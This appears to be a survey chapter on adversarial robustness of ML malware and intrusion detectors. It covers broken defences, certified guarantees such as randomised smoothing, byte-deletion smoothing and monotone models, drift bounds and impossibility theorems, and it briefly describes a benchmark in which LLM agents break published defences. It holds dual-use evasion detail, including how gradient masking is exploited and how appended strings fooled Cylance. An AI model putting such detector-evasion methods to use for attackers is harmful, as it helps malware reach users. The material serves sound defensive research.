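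Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. The next year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past most of the defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). By then the developers knew to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but the ones they tried were too weak.

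The most common fault was gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradient from the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.9 and flags anything above 0.5. If its developer adds a step that rounds the score to 0 or 1, a tiny change to the file leaves the output at exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But any change that would have lowered the original score to 0.4 still gets the file through. An attacker can find such a change by querying the detector or by using a different loss function.

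Testing with a standard gradient attack can overstate a model's robustness even when the defense doesn't deliberately mask gradients. A model trained with the modified one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 51.31% robust accuracy against 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

### Rules for testing a defence

Several of the people who had broken these defences set out how to test one properly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Their main rules are:

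- State a threat model precise enough that an experiment could refute the claim.
- Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it.
- Design attacks for the particular defence. If an existing attack fails, find out why and change it.
- Try as hard as possible to break your own defence before publishing it.
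- When attacking someone else's defence, stay within the threat model its developers stated.

Running well-known attacks with their usual settings is not enough to show that a defence works, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. RobustBench has a similar limitation because it tests every model with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is much stronger than a single run of PGD, but an attack designed for one particular model might lower that model's score.

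Random testing is even less informative. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searching for one may find it quickly.

Carlini and colleagues accept that small changes to pixels are a poor model of real attacks. They argue that testing with such changes is still useful, because a model that fails will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although passing proves much less. The argument is weaker for malware detectors, because changes to the features that fool the detector may not correspond to any working program.

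### Can AI agents do the retesting?

Retesting defences takes skilled work, and researchers publish new ones faster than others can check them. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents could do this work. An agent receives the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a set limit to fool the defence. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

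Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46 of them, which gave 51 defences because some papers had more than one version. If experts cannot run most published defences, nobody is likely to have checked them.

The best agent in March 2025, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. On 24 defences that Google researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises, this agent broke 13, and one based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Much of the difficulty therefore came from handling messy research code. In 20 of its 40 failures, the best agent never got the defence into a form it could attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library.

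Some of the defences already had published breaks, which the models might have seen in training. This probably did not raise the scores much, because giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not noticeably help it.

These scores are a lower bound on what agents can do now, because programming was the main obstacle and much better programming models have come out since March 2025. Attacking a defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model, so a conference could have an agent attack every defence submitted to it. A failed attack would be little evidence that a defence works, but a successful one would spare other researchers from building on a defence that does not.

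## What can be proved about a detector?

However many attacks a detector survives, the next one may succeed. A certificate settles the matter for one detector f, one input x and one set A(x) of changed versions, by proving that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x)

The proof covers changes to the input, unlike the partition-and-vote guarantee, which covers changes to the training data. The proof does not show that f(x) is correct, since a detector can give the same wrong answer for a file and every variant of it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a detector classifies correctly and with a certificate. This share is a lower bound on the detector's true robust accuracy.

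A deployed detector may receive files that an attacker has already altered. Suppose it labels a file benign and certifies that changing up to 100 bytes would not change that label. Then the attacker cannot have made the file by changing 100 or fewer bytes of one that the detector would have flagged.

### Checking a network directly

For a detector that adds up weighted features, the certificate is the gap between the score and the threshold, divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. For the toy detector, with a score of 2.5 and a threshold of 1, this is 0.72. Its yes-or-no features can only change by 1, which is more than 0.72, so the certificate is valid but covers no change that an attacker could make.

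Neural networks are much harder to verify. The usual unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the permitted changes could make a unit's input either positive or negative, an exact verifier has to consider both cases, and 30 such units give about a billion combinations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had shown an exact method working on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Even at that size, verification worked only if the developers had trained the network in a way that limited what it could learn.

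Conservative methods give up some precision to save time. They compute a range for each unit, layer by layer. If input a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and input b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score is still above the threshold, the file has a certificate. But the simplest version of this method ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. For a − a, it would give a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Such errors build up over many layers, and the method then fails to certify files that are safe.

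*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) applied this kind of bound to documents. It treats a PDF as a tree of objects and measures change by a distance between trees. The choice of distance mattered because earlier attempts to retrain detectors on attacked files had drastically raised the false positive rate. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rebuilds much of the document. The detector also made attacks that went beyond the certified changes harder, but without any proof.

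### Smoothing a detector with random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's internals. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, and returns the detector's most common answer.

Suppose the detector classifies a noisy copy of an input as malicious with probability p. An attacker who moves the input by a distance d moves the distribution of noisy copies by d. The old and new distributions overlap, and the detector's output on a given copy doesn't depend on which distribution it came from, so a small move can change p by only a limited amount.

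Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. The move does the most damage if the detector's benign answers all lie in the direction of the move, beyond a flat boundary. The distance from the original input to that boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The attacker changes the majority only by moving the centre of the cloud to the boundary, where half of the copies are benign. The certified radius for two classes is therefore

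R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from σ and p alone.

The defender cannot calculate p exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it from a sample. If the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample as malicious, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for the same σ. Such a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender chooses in advance.

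Smoothing works with networks of any size, but each decision takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model, and the noise destroys information. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got these results, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows the attacker to change one pixel by its full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each. The guarantee doesn't cover slight rotations or shifts of the image, because they change nearly every pixel.

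### Counting edits to a program

Distance makes even less sense for the bytes of a program, because byte values are codes. On common processors, 116 and 117 can stand for the opposite instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal". Inserting one byte near the start of a file also shifts every later byte, so two almost identical programs can be very far apart. Threat models based on this kind of distance are a clear example of the unrealistic ones criticized in the NSF's 2023 agenda.

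Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, therefore measured change by the number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into another. Their method deletes bytes instead of adding noise:

1. Make a copy of the file and delete each byte with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Classify what remains, using a network trained on files with deletions.
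3. Repeat this many times, and flag the file if the share of malicious answers is at least a threshold ν.

Deleting bytes is enough to protect against all three kinds of edit. If the attacker inserts or substitutes r bytes, there is a probability of qʳ that the random deletions remove every one of them. What remains is then something that the original file could also have produced. The same reasoning works in reverse for bytes that the attacker deletes. So r edits can lower the share of malicious answers by at most 1 − qʳ. If that share is μ for the original file, the detector still flags the altered one after up to

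r = log(1 + ν − μ) / log q

edits, rounded down. With q = 0.995, ν = 0.5 and μ = 0.95, this comes to 119 edits.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with MalConv, a well-known network that reads a program's bytes directly:

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified edits | As a share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.03% |
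| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.23% |

At the 99.5% setting, the detector was correct and certified against 128 edits on 91% of test files. Surprisingly, a detector can lose 99% of a program and still be right this often. The result depends on the data, though. On a second collection, from VirusTotal, deleting 99% of the bytes cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

A better network would hardly increase these radii. Even if it classified every copy as malicious, the radius at the 99.5% setting would be only 138 edits, and the median is already 137. The defender can instead raise this limit to 597 edits by lowering ν to 5%, so that a file counts as malicious when just 5% of its copies do. Benign files then get much smaller certificates, but few attackers want to make a benign file look malicious. By adjusting the thresholds, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius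 for malware to as much as 582 edits without losing accuracy.

Huang and colleagues ran a set of industry detection rules on their files to show that 128 edits can matter. Fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could escape most of those rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers. But learned detectors face larger changes. The Cylance bypass appended strings from a video game to the file, and an attacker can append thousands of bytes. In tests of six published attacks with no limit on edits, four typically made far more edits than the certificate covers. The smoothed detector still had the lowest attack success rate against four of the six, but the certificate does not guarantee that result.

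Short inputs are also difficult to certify, even against small changes. The attack on Gmail's file-type model changed only 13 bytes, but that model reads just 1,536 bytes, and deleting 99.5% of them would leave about eight.

The accuracy figures also don't show the false alarm rate. A detector with 96.5% accuracy misclassifies 3.5% of files. If benign files had that error rate, a company scanning a million of them a day would get about 35,000 false alarms daily.

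### Certified malware detection in 2026

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) randomizes a program's features instead of its bytes. It divides EMBER's 2,381 features into groups of about 50. To make each copy, the method sets a randomly chosen fifth of the groups to zero, then adds normally distributed noise with σ = 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. The detector classifies 50 copies, takes the majority answer, and computes a radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula.

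That formula assumes noise on every feature, so its certificate isn't valid here. Suppose the detector flags a copy if one feature is at least 5, and the feature's value in the file is exactly 5. The feature stays untouched in 72% of copies, receives noise in 8% and becomes zero in 20%. The detector then flags about 76% of copies, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. But if the attacker lowers the feature to 4.99, which is within that radius, the detector stops flagging the untouched copies and the majority becomes benign. The example is realistic because the detector consists of decision trees, which split files at thresholds like this one.

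When all 50 copies agree, the formula gives a radius of about 0.3. Even if valid, a radius this small would guarantee little. One of the features is the file's size in bytes, so unless the defender rescales it, adding a single byte changes that feature by 1, which is more than the radius allows.

The experiments by Giri and colleagues do not show that smoothing protects a detector against real attacks. They rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's instructions but not its function. The unprotected detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the attack was too weak to test either. The smoothed detector did clearly better only when the researchers also disturbed the features at random. At the highest level of disturbance, it caught 99.60% of the files and the unprotected detector caught 84.14%. However, the smoothed detector had trained on similar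 disturbances, and a real attacker has no reason to make random ones.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a proof for a related problem, where an attacker can change continuous and discrete inputs together. Earlier certificates covered only one kind or the other. The framework is aimed at models that combine several kinds of input, but a program's features are also mixed, since some vary smoothly and others are either present or absent.

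### Detectors that only count evidence of malice

Another kind of proof holds for any number of changes. A detector is monotone if increasing a feature can never lower its score. If the attacker can only increase features, no amount of added content will get a detected file through. The toy detector would be monotone without its negative weights for the help page, the licence text and the icons. The malicious file's score would then stay at 2.5 whatever the attacker added. But a help page could no longer prevent a false alarm on a benign program that runs a hidden script and contacts an unknown server.

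Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through the features of an existing detector and asked which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept those that were hard to change in at least one direction and dropped the rest, such as the network addresses a program contacts. Several features needed redesigning:

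- A program can easily open extra files, but may be unable to open fewer. The number of files opened became a series of yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32".
- An attacker can swap one packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, for another. Separate features for each packer became a single one for any packer.
- A trusted digital signature is evidence that a program is benign. The feature became the absence of a signature from a particular trusted company, since removing a signature is easy and getting one is hard.

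This redesign is essential because a monotone model gives no protection if the attacker can lower its feature values by adding content. For instance, padding a file with other bytes lowers the frequency of a given byte value.

Incer and colleagues used scans of 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. In their main comparison, they trained decision trees on scans from before a given date and tested them on the scans right after it. Averaged over five dates, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a 1.0% false positive rate, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for an ordinary detector that used all the features. A system that flagged a file if either model did caught 73% at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone model accounted for 56 of those 73 percentage points, and adding to a file cannot hide the malware it catches. The other 17 points remained open to evasion.

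The proof does not cover drift. The monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first and 44% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%.

Microsoft put monotone models into its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues' work. It runs them alongside ordinary models because they catch less malware overall. Microsoft reported that one of them blocked malware that no other model caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. It did not say how many of those files had content added to deceive a detector, or how many false alarms the model raised. Microsoft also wrote that this kind of model stops the trick used against Cylance, which is true if adding strings to a file cannot lower the value of any feature.

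An attacker can still rewrite the malware so that it needs fewer suspicious functions, and might also evade detection by signing it. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not get a signature from a trusted company, but Microsoft described criminals who impersonated real businesses and obtained trusted certificates to sign malware. Incer and colleagues' detector trusted only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones, so a certificate in the name of a little-known business would not have helped an attacker, but a key stolen from one of the trusted companies would have. Microsoft's monotone models avoid the problem because they do not use signatures.

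The same principle applies to monitoring running programs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in the log of a program's behaviour can raise the program's malware score but never lower it, so an attacker cannot hide earlier behaviour by adding harmless-looking activity. A likely drawback is that benign programs that run for weeks also accumulate suspicious lines, and their scores can never fall.

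### Certificates for network traffic

Traffic features have very different units. A connection might last 0.2 seconds and contain 5,000 packets, so adding equal noise to both numbers would overwhelm the duration and barely change the packet count. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate noise level to each feature. This raised the average certified radius from 0.20 to 0.42 on one dataset for Kitsune, an intrusion detector that learns only from normal traffic.

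The certificates for Kitsune cover benign traffic. They show that small changes to that traffic won't cause false alarms, but they don't rule out an intruder disguising an attack. Wang and colleagues also certified attack traffic, such as password guessing, for the two other systems in the study.

BARS took about 20 seconds to certify 1,000 of Kitsune's inputs, while two exact verifiers took between 7,000 and 14,000 seconds. Much of the gap arose because the verifiers check one radius at a time and the researchers ran them for 100 radii. Checking one radius would have taken one or two minutes. The verifiers could not handle one of the other systems, because its network used sine functions.

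Wang and colleagues also used the radius as an alarm. Botnet traffic that an attack had altered to look benign tended to lie close to the detector's boundary and so have a small radius. Flagging small radii caught all of this traffic, and about 95% of the alarms were correct. This experimental result carries no guarantee, and the attack was not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for alterations that give the traffic a larger radius.

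A network operator also can't tell from a radius in feature space which real changes it covers, since one extra packet alters several features at once. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed certificates against an attacker who can pad packets, delay them and insert dummy ones, all in the same connection. In tests of six models on two datasets, they reported much stronger guarantees than those from plain smoothing, BARS or RS-Del, with very little loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic.

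The certificate still doesn't cover larger changes, so Yan and colleagues added an anomaly detector to catch traffic that has been changed enough to look abnormal. This works as long as the anomaly detector catches every change too large for the certificate. If the certificate covers up to 20 dummy packets and the anomaly detector detects only 50 or more, an attacker can add 30 and avoid both. The anomaly detector has no certificate of its own, and an attacker might also divide the attack among several connections that each look harmless.

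### Bounding the error on new data

Certificates concern altered versions of a single input. Drift needs a bound on the error over a whole new distribution. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved one in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For any detector h from a class of possible detectors H,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ + λ

- The error on old data is h's ordinary risk, which the defender can estimate from labelled files.
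- Δ measures how far the inputs have changed, as seen by detectors in H. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on old inputs and on new ones. Δ is the largest difference for any pair. Estimating it requires no labels.
- λ is the smallest total of old and new error that any one detector in H can achieve. Estimating it requires labels for the new data.

To prove the bound, let h* be the detector that achieves λ. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on new data at most Δ more often than on old data, and on old data they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. With an old error of 2%, Δ of 10% and λ of 3%, the new error is at most 15%.

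Both extra terms cause problems in practice. Suppose that two detectors in H disagree only on apps that call a function introduced last year. They agree on all older apps but might disagree on 90% of new ones. In that case Δ is at least 90% and the bound is useless, even if the function has nothing to do with malware. A richer class of detectors contains more such pairs. AdvDA, the drift-adaptive detector that makes old and new files look alike to its classifier, is designed to reduce Δ.

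Real drift raises λ. If remote-control tools make up 8% of inputs in both periods but change from always benign to always malicious, every detector that relies on the same features misclassifies them in one period or the other, so λ is at least 8%. Unlabelled data cannot reveal this. An attacker can also raise λ by making malware indistinguishable from legitimate tools.

Like ordinary risk, the bound weights all errors equally, so a defender who cares about misses has to apply it to malicious files separately.

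### Training for the worst mixture

Distributionally robust training prepares for a set U of possible distributions instead of one. It looks for

min over θ of max over Q in U of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) from Q

If U contains every distribution that results from moving each training input by at most ε, this becomes adversarial training. For drift, a natural choice of U is every mixture of known malware families. Suppose that family A makes up 90% of today's malware and family B 10%:

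| Detector | Misses in A | Misses in B | Misses today | Misses in the worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 30% | 3.9% | 30% |
| Robust | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Ordinary training selects the first detector, and robust training selects the second. A detector's miss rate is highest when all the malware comes from the family it misses most often, so a limit on the miss rate for that family holds for every mixture of families. The second detector protects better against changes in the mixture, but it misses 1.1 percentage points more of today's malware than the first.

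The gain can disappear with large neural networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that networks able to fit their training data perfectly did no better on the worst group of test examples unless the researchers also limited how closely the networks fit the data. A network that makes no training errors already has the lowest possible loss on every group, so changing the groups' weights does not affect what it learns. The guarantee also requires labels for each family and does not cover a new family, which is outside U.

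### Coverage without a correct model

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), gives a guarantee that holds however bad the detector is. The output is a set of labels, and the defender chooses how often the set must contain the true one. For a 95% guarantee with 999 calibration files:

1. Give each calibration file a score that is higher the worse its true label fits the model's prediction.
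2. Put the scores in order and take the 950th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new file, include each label whose score is at or below the limit.

If both labels qualify, or neither does, the system abstains. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 old files and the new one is equally likely. The new file's score for its true label is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the first 950, and ties can only increase that chance. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the IID assumption, so any IID data satisfy it.

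The defender has to label calibration data and handle abstentions. A weak detector meets the guarantee by abstaining more often. The 95% is an average over all files, so when malware is rare, the sets could leave out the true label for every malicious file. The defender can prevent this by calibrating on malicious files alone. At least 95% of new malware then gets a set that includes "malicious", as long as the new malware is exchangeable with the malware used for calibration.

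Drift breaks that condition, which is why Transcendent's thresholds lost their guaranteed rejection rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) restored the guarantee for changes in P(x) by giving more weight to calibration files of the kinds that have become more common. The defender needs to know how much more common each kind has become, and weighting cannot help with a kind that is missing from the calibration set.

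An evasion attack deliberately breaks exchangeability. An attacker who keeps altering a file until its score for "malicious" passes the limit has chosen the file's rank among the scores, so coverage for such files can be zero.

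## Are there limits that no learning method can pass?

A few theorems set limits that no method of a given kind can pass, whereas failed defences and small certificates might only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. One of these theorems is Kearns and Li's bound on corrupted training data. The others concern perfect detection, altered inputs, drift, backdoors and filters, and each rests on assumptions that a real detector may not meet.

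### No detector is right about every program

Fred Cohen proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can identify every virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that copies itself into other programs. Suppose a perfect detector, D, exists. An attacker could then write a program that runs D on its own code, infects other programs if D labels it "not a virus", and infects nothing if D labels it "virus". D would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot be perfect.

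David Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derives the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Attaching infection code to the end of any harmless program creates a virus exactly when the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Similar arguments rule out perfect detectors for almost any other program behaviour. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several more undecidable tasks in malware analysis, such as recognising programs that misbehave only after a trigger.

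These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a defender could in principle run a program until it finished or repeated an earlier state, which would show it never finishes. But Evans points out that even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with over 39,000 digits.

Cohen's theorem rules out only perfect detection. It guarantees that a detector makes at least one error but sets no minimum error rate, so a detector that caught 99.99% of malware with very few false alarms would not contradict it. Even Cohen's contradictory program need not do any damage. If the detector flags it, the only error is a false alarm about a program that nobody needs. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses. He also observed that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, but that some other virus can get past that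 scheme.

### Errors lie close to most inputs

Other theorems assume a detector that can make errors and bound how far an attacker has to move an input before the detector misclassifies it. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that contains a reasonable share of the probability.

The simplest case has inputs with 10,000 features, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A typical input lies about 100 from the centre (the square root of 10,000), and two random inputs lie about 141 apart. Suppose a model errs on 1% of inputs. The errors are as far as possible from the other inputs if they all lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 from the centre. Even then, half of all inputs lie on the same side of the centre as the boundary, so they are within 2.33 of an error. If the errors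 form any other shape, at least half of all inputs are still that close to one.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the general rule for an error rate μ below one half:

median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the limit, from 2.33 to 4.75. Ford and colleagues applied the rule to images with added random noise, where the noise does follow a normal distribution, and found that trained networks came close to the limit.

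Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested a similar bound on an artificial task with 500 features. A network had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

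However, the bound applies only to models that make some errors. A simpler network whose design suited the task learned a perfect solution from the same amount of data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the same network had adversarial examples, even though it made no errors on 20 million test points.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a bound that does not depend on the classifier's error rate. The proof assumes that a smooth function produces each input from a list of normally distributed numbers, so that moving the list by a distance t moves the input by at most L × t. For any classifier, if no label covers more than half of the inputs, a change of size 2L is enough to alter the label of over 80% of them. Inputs with rare labels are even more vulnerable. If a detector calls 1% of inputs malicious, the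 general form of the bound implies that more than 99.9% of those lie within 2L of an input that it calls benign.

This limit would apply to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore concluded that if human vision withstands small changes to photographs, natural images cannot come from a smooth function that takes a long list of numbers as input.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made the role of the data explicit. One of them was Tom Goldstein, who told the 2018 workshop in Berkeley that robustness has limits no design can overcome. In their model, every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns a given class to at most half of the possible inputs. U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if the inputs are spread evenly and larger if they cluster. A random input from the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial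 example within a distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For evenly spread data and ε = 1, the bound is 99.97%. With 10,000 features, inputs can be up to 100 apart, so a change of size 1 is small. But if U is very large, the bound can fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

More features do not by themselves make inputs easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the distance an attacker needs grows in exact proportion to the size of the image, so enlarging the images does not help the attacker. How easy the inputs are to attack depends on how widely the data spread. They concluded that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

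*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data put much of their probability into small volumes, and real data do cluster in this way. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tried to measure concentration of measure on real images and found that it could not be the only cause of adversarial examples. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that concentration alone would allow a classifier to err on as few as 6.3% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best model in RobustBench errs on about a quarter, so concentration explains little of the gap, though nobody knows whether a classifier that good can be learned. The concentration theorems are still a popular explanation, presented for example in *The Role of Input Dimensionality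 in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026).

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) shows that when inputs consist of discrete features, such as the bytes of a program, the number of features an attacker has to change grows only with the square root of the total. For a file of a million bytes, that suggests changing roughly a thousand. But the result assumes that features vary independently, which bytes in a program do not, since most combinations of bytes do not run. The paper also shows that an attacker can poison training data by replacing roughly √m of the m examples with other correctly labelled ones, which can make a particular failure almost certain if it already had a modest chance of happening.

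A simpler limit requires no assumption about dimensions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that even a classifier that makes no errors on unmodified inputs can fail if an attacker can make inputs from one class identical to inputs from the other. Suppose that criminals can give 30% of their malware exactly the same features as some ordinary programs. Any detector that uses only those features must either miss that malware or flag the ordinary programs. More training data would not help, but adding a feature that still differs between the two might.

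### Robust learning can take more data

A robust detector may exist and still be hard to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness.

A version with 10,000 features shows why. Each feature averages either +1 or −1 in malicious inputs and the opposite in benign ones. Every feature has a standard deviation of 5, so no single feature reveals much. A detector can use the feature values of one malicious example as weights, multiply each feature of a new input by its weight and add up the results. The total averages about 10,000 for malicious inputs and −10,000 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the detector errs on fewer than one input in 1,000.

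Most of each weight is random noise, though, and the attacker can exploit this. Shifting every feature by 0.4 against the sign of its weight lowers the total by about 16,000, and about 99% of malicious inputs get through. If each weight is instead an average over 100 malicious examples, much of the noise cancels out. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 4,000, and the detector almost never makes a mistake.

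Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for any learning method, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. In the proof, the attacker has the same training examples as the learner and subtracts from each feature whatever anyone could learn about it from those examples. When there are few examples, small changes are enough to make malicious and benign inputs look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples.

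The result depends on the kind of feature. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a task in which every feature is either +1 or −1. A detector can then remove small changes by rounding each altered value to the nearer of the two, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Many features of programs are also yes-or-no, but an attacker can switch some of them from no to yes by adding code, and rounding does not undo that.

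The extra examples also do not need labels. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) reports a proof that, with unlabelled data, robust learning can require no more labels than ordinary learning. Carmon and colleagues' experiment with 500,000 extra images is consistent with this result. The result is encouraging for malware detection, where unlabelled files are plentiful but labels are scarce.

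### Or more computation than anyone has

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubted that data were the main obstacle. They proved that, for a broad set of tasks where a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one if computing time is unlimited. They also constructed a task on which ordinary learning is easy, but robust learning takes an exponential number of steps for any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as most common methods do. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended this hardness result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

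In the cryptographic task, each input begins with one bit that gives its class. The remaining bits are truly random in one class and come from a cryptographic generator in the other. Any learner will discover that the first bit gives the class, but an attacker can flip it. The learner then has to tell the generator's output from random bits, which would mean breaking the generator. Someone who holds the generator's secret key can do this easily, so a robust classifier exists, but nobody can learn it from examples in a reasonable time.

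Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, strengthened this result and also gave the best reply to it. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, then the task can serve as a building block for cryptography. It would be very surprising if classifying photographs of cats and dogs could be used this way, so they suggest that natural tasks probably have an efficient learning method that researchers have not found yet. They add that their definition of "hard to learn" is demanding, which weakens the argument.

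Their reply is less reassuring for malware, because attackers can deliberately put cryptography into the inputs. Packed malware may encrypt its harmful part, and no amount of training will let a static model decrypt it. But the program must decrypt that part before running it, so a behavioural model can still observe what the code does.

Attackers have limited computing power too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task in which adversarial examples exist, but an attacker with realistic resources is much less likely to find them than one with unlimited computing power. Nobody has yet built a practical malware detector on this principle.

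### Drift cannot be corrected without labels or assumptions

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on the error on new data that has two extra terms, one for how far the inputs have changed and one for how well any single detector could do on both old and new data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that neither term can be dropped when the learner has labels only for the old data.

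Suppose 30% of this year's apps call a function that did not exist last year. These apps could all be malicious or all be benign. In both cases, the learner receives the same labelled old apps and the same unlabelled new ones, so it labels the new apps the same way. In at least one case, it mislabels at least half of the apps that call the function, which is at least 15% of this year's apps.

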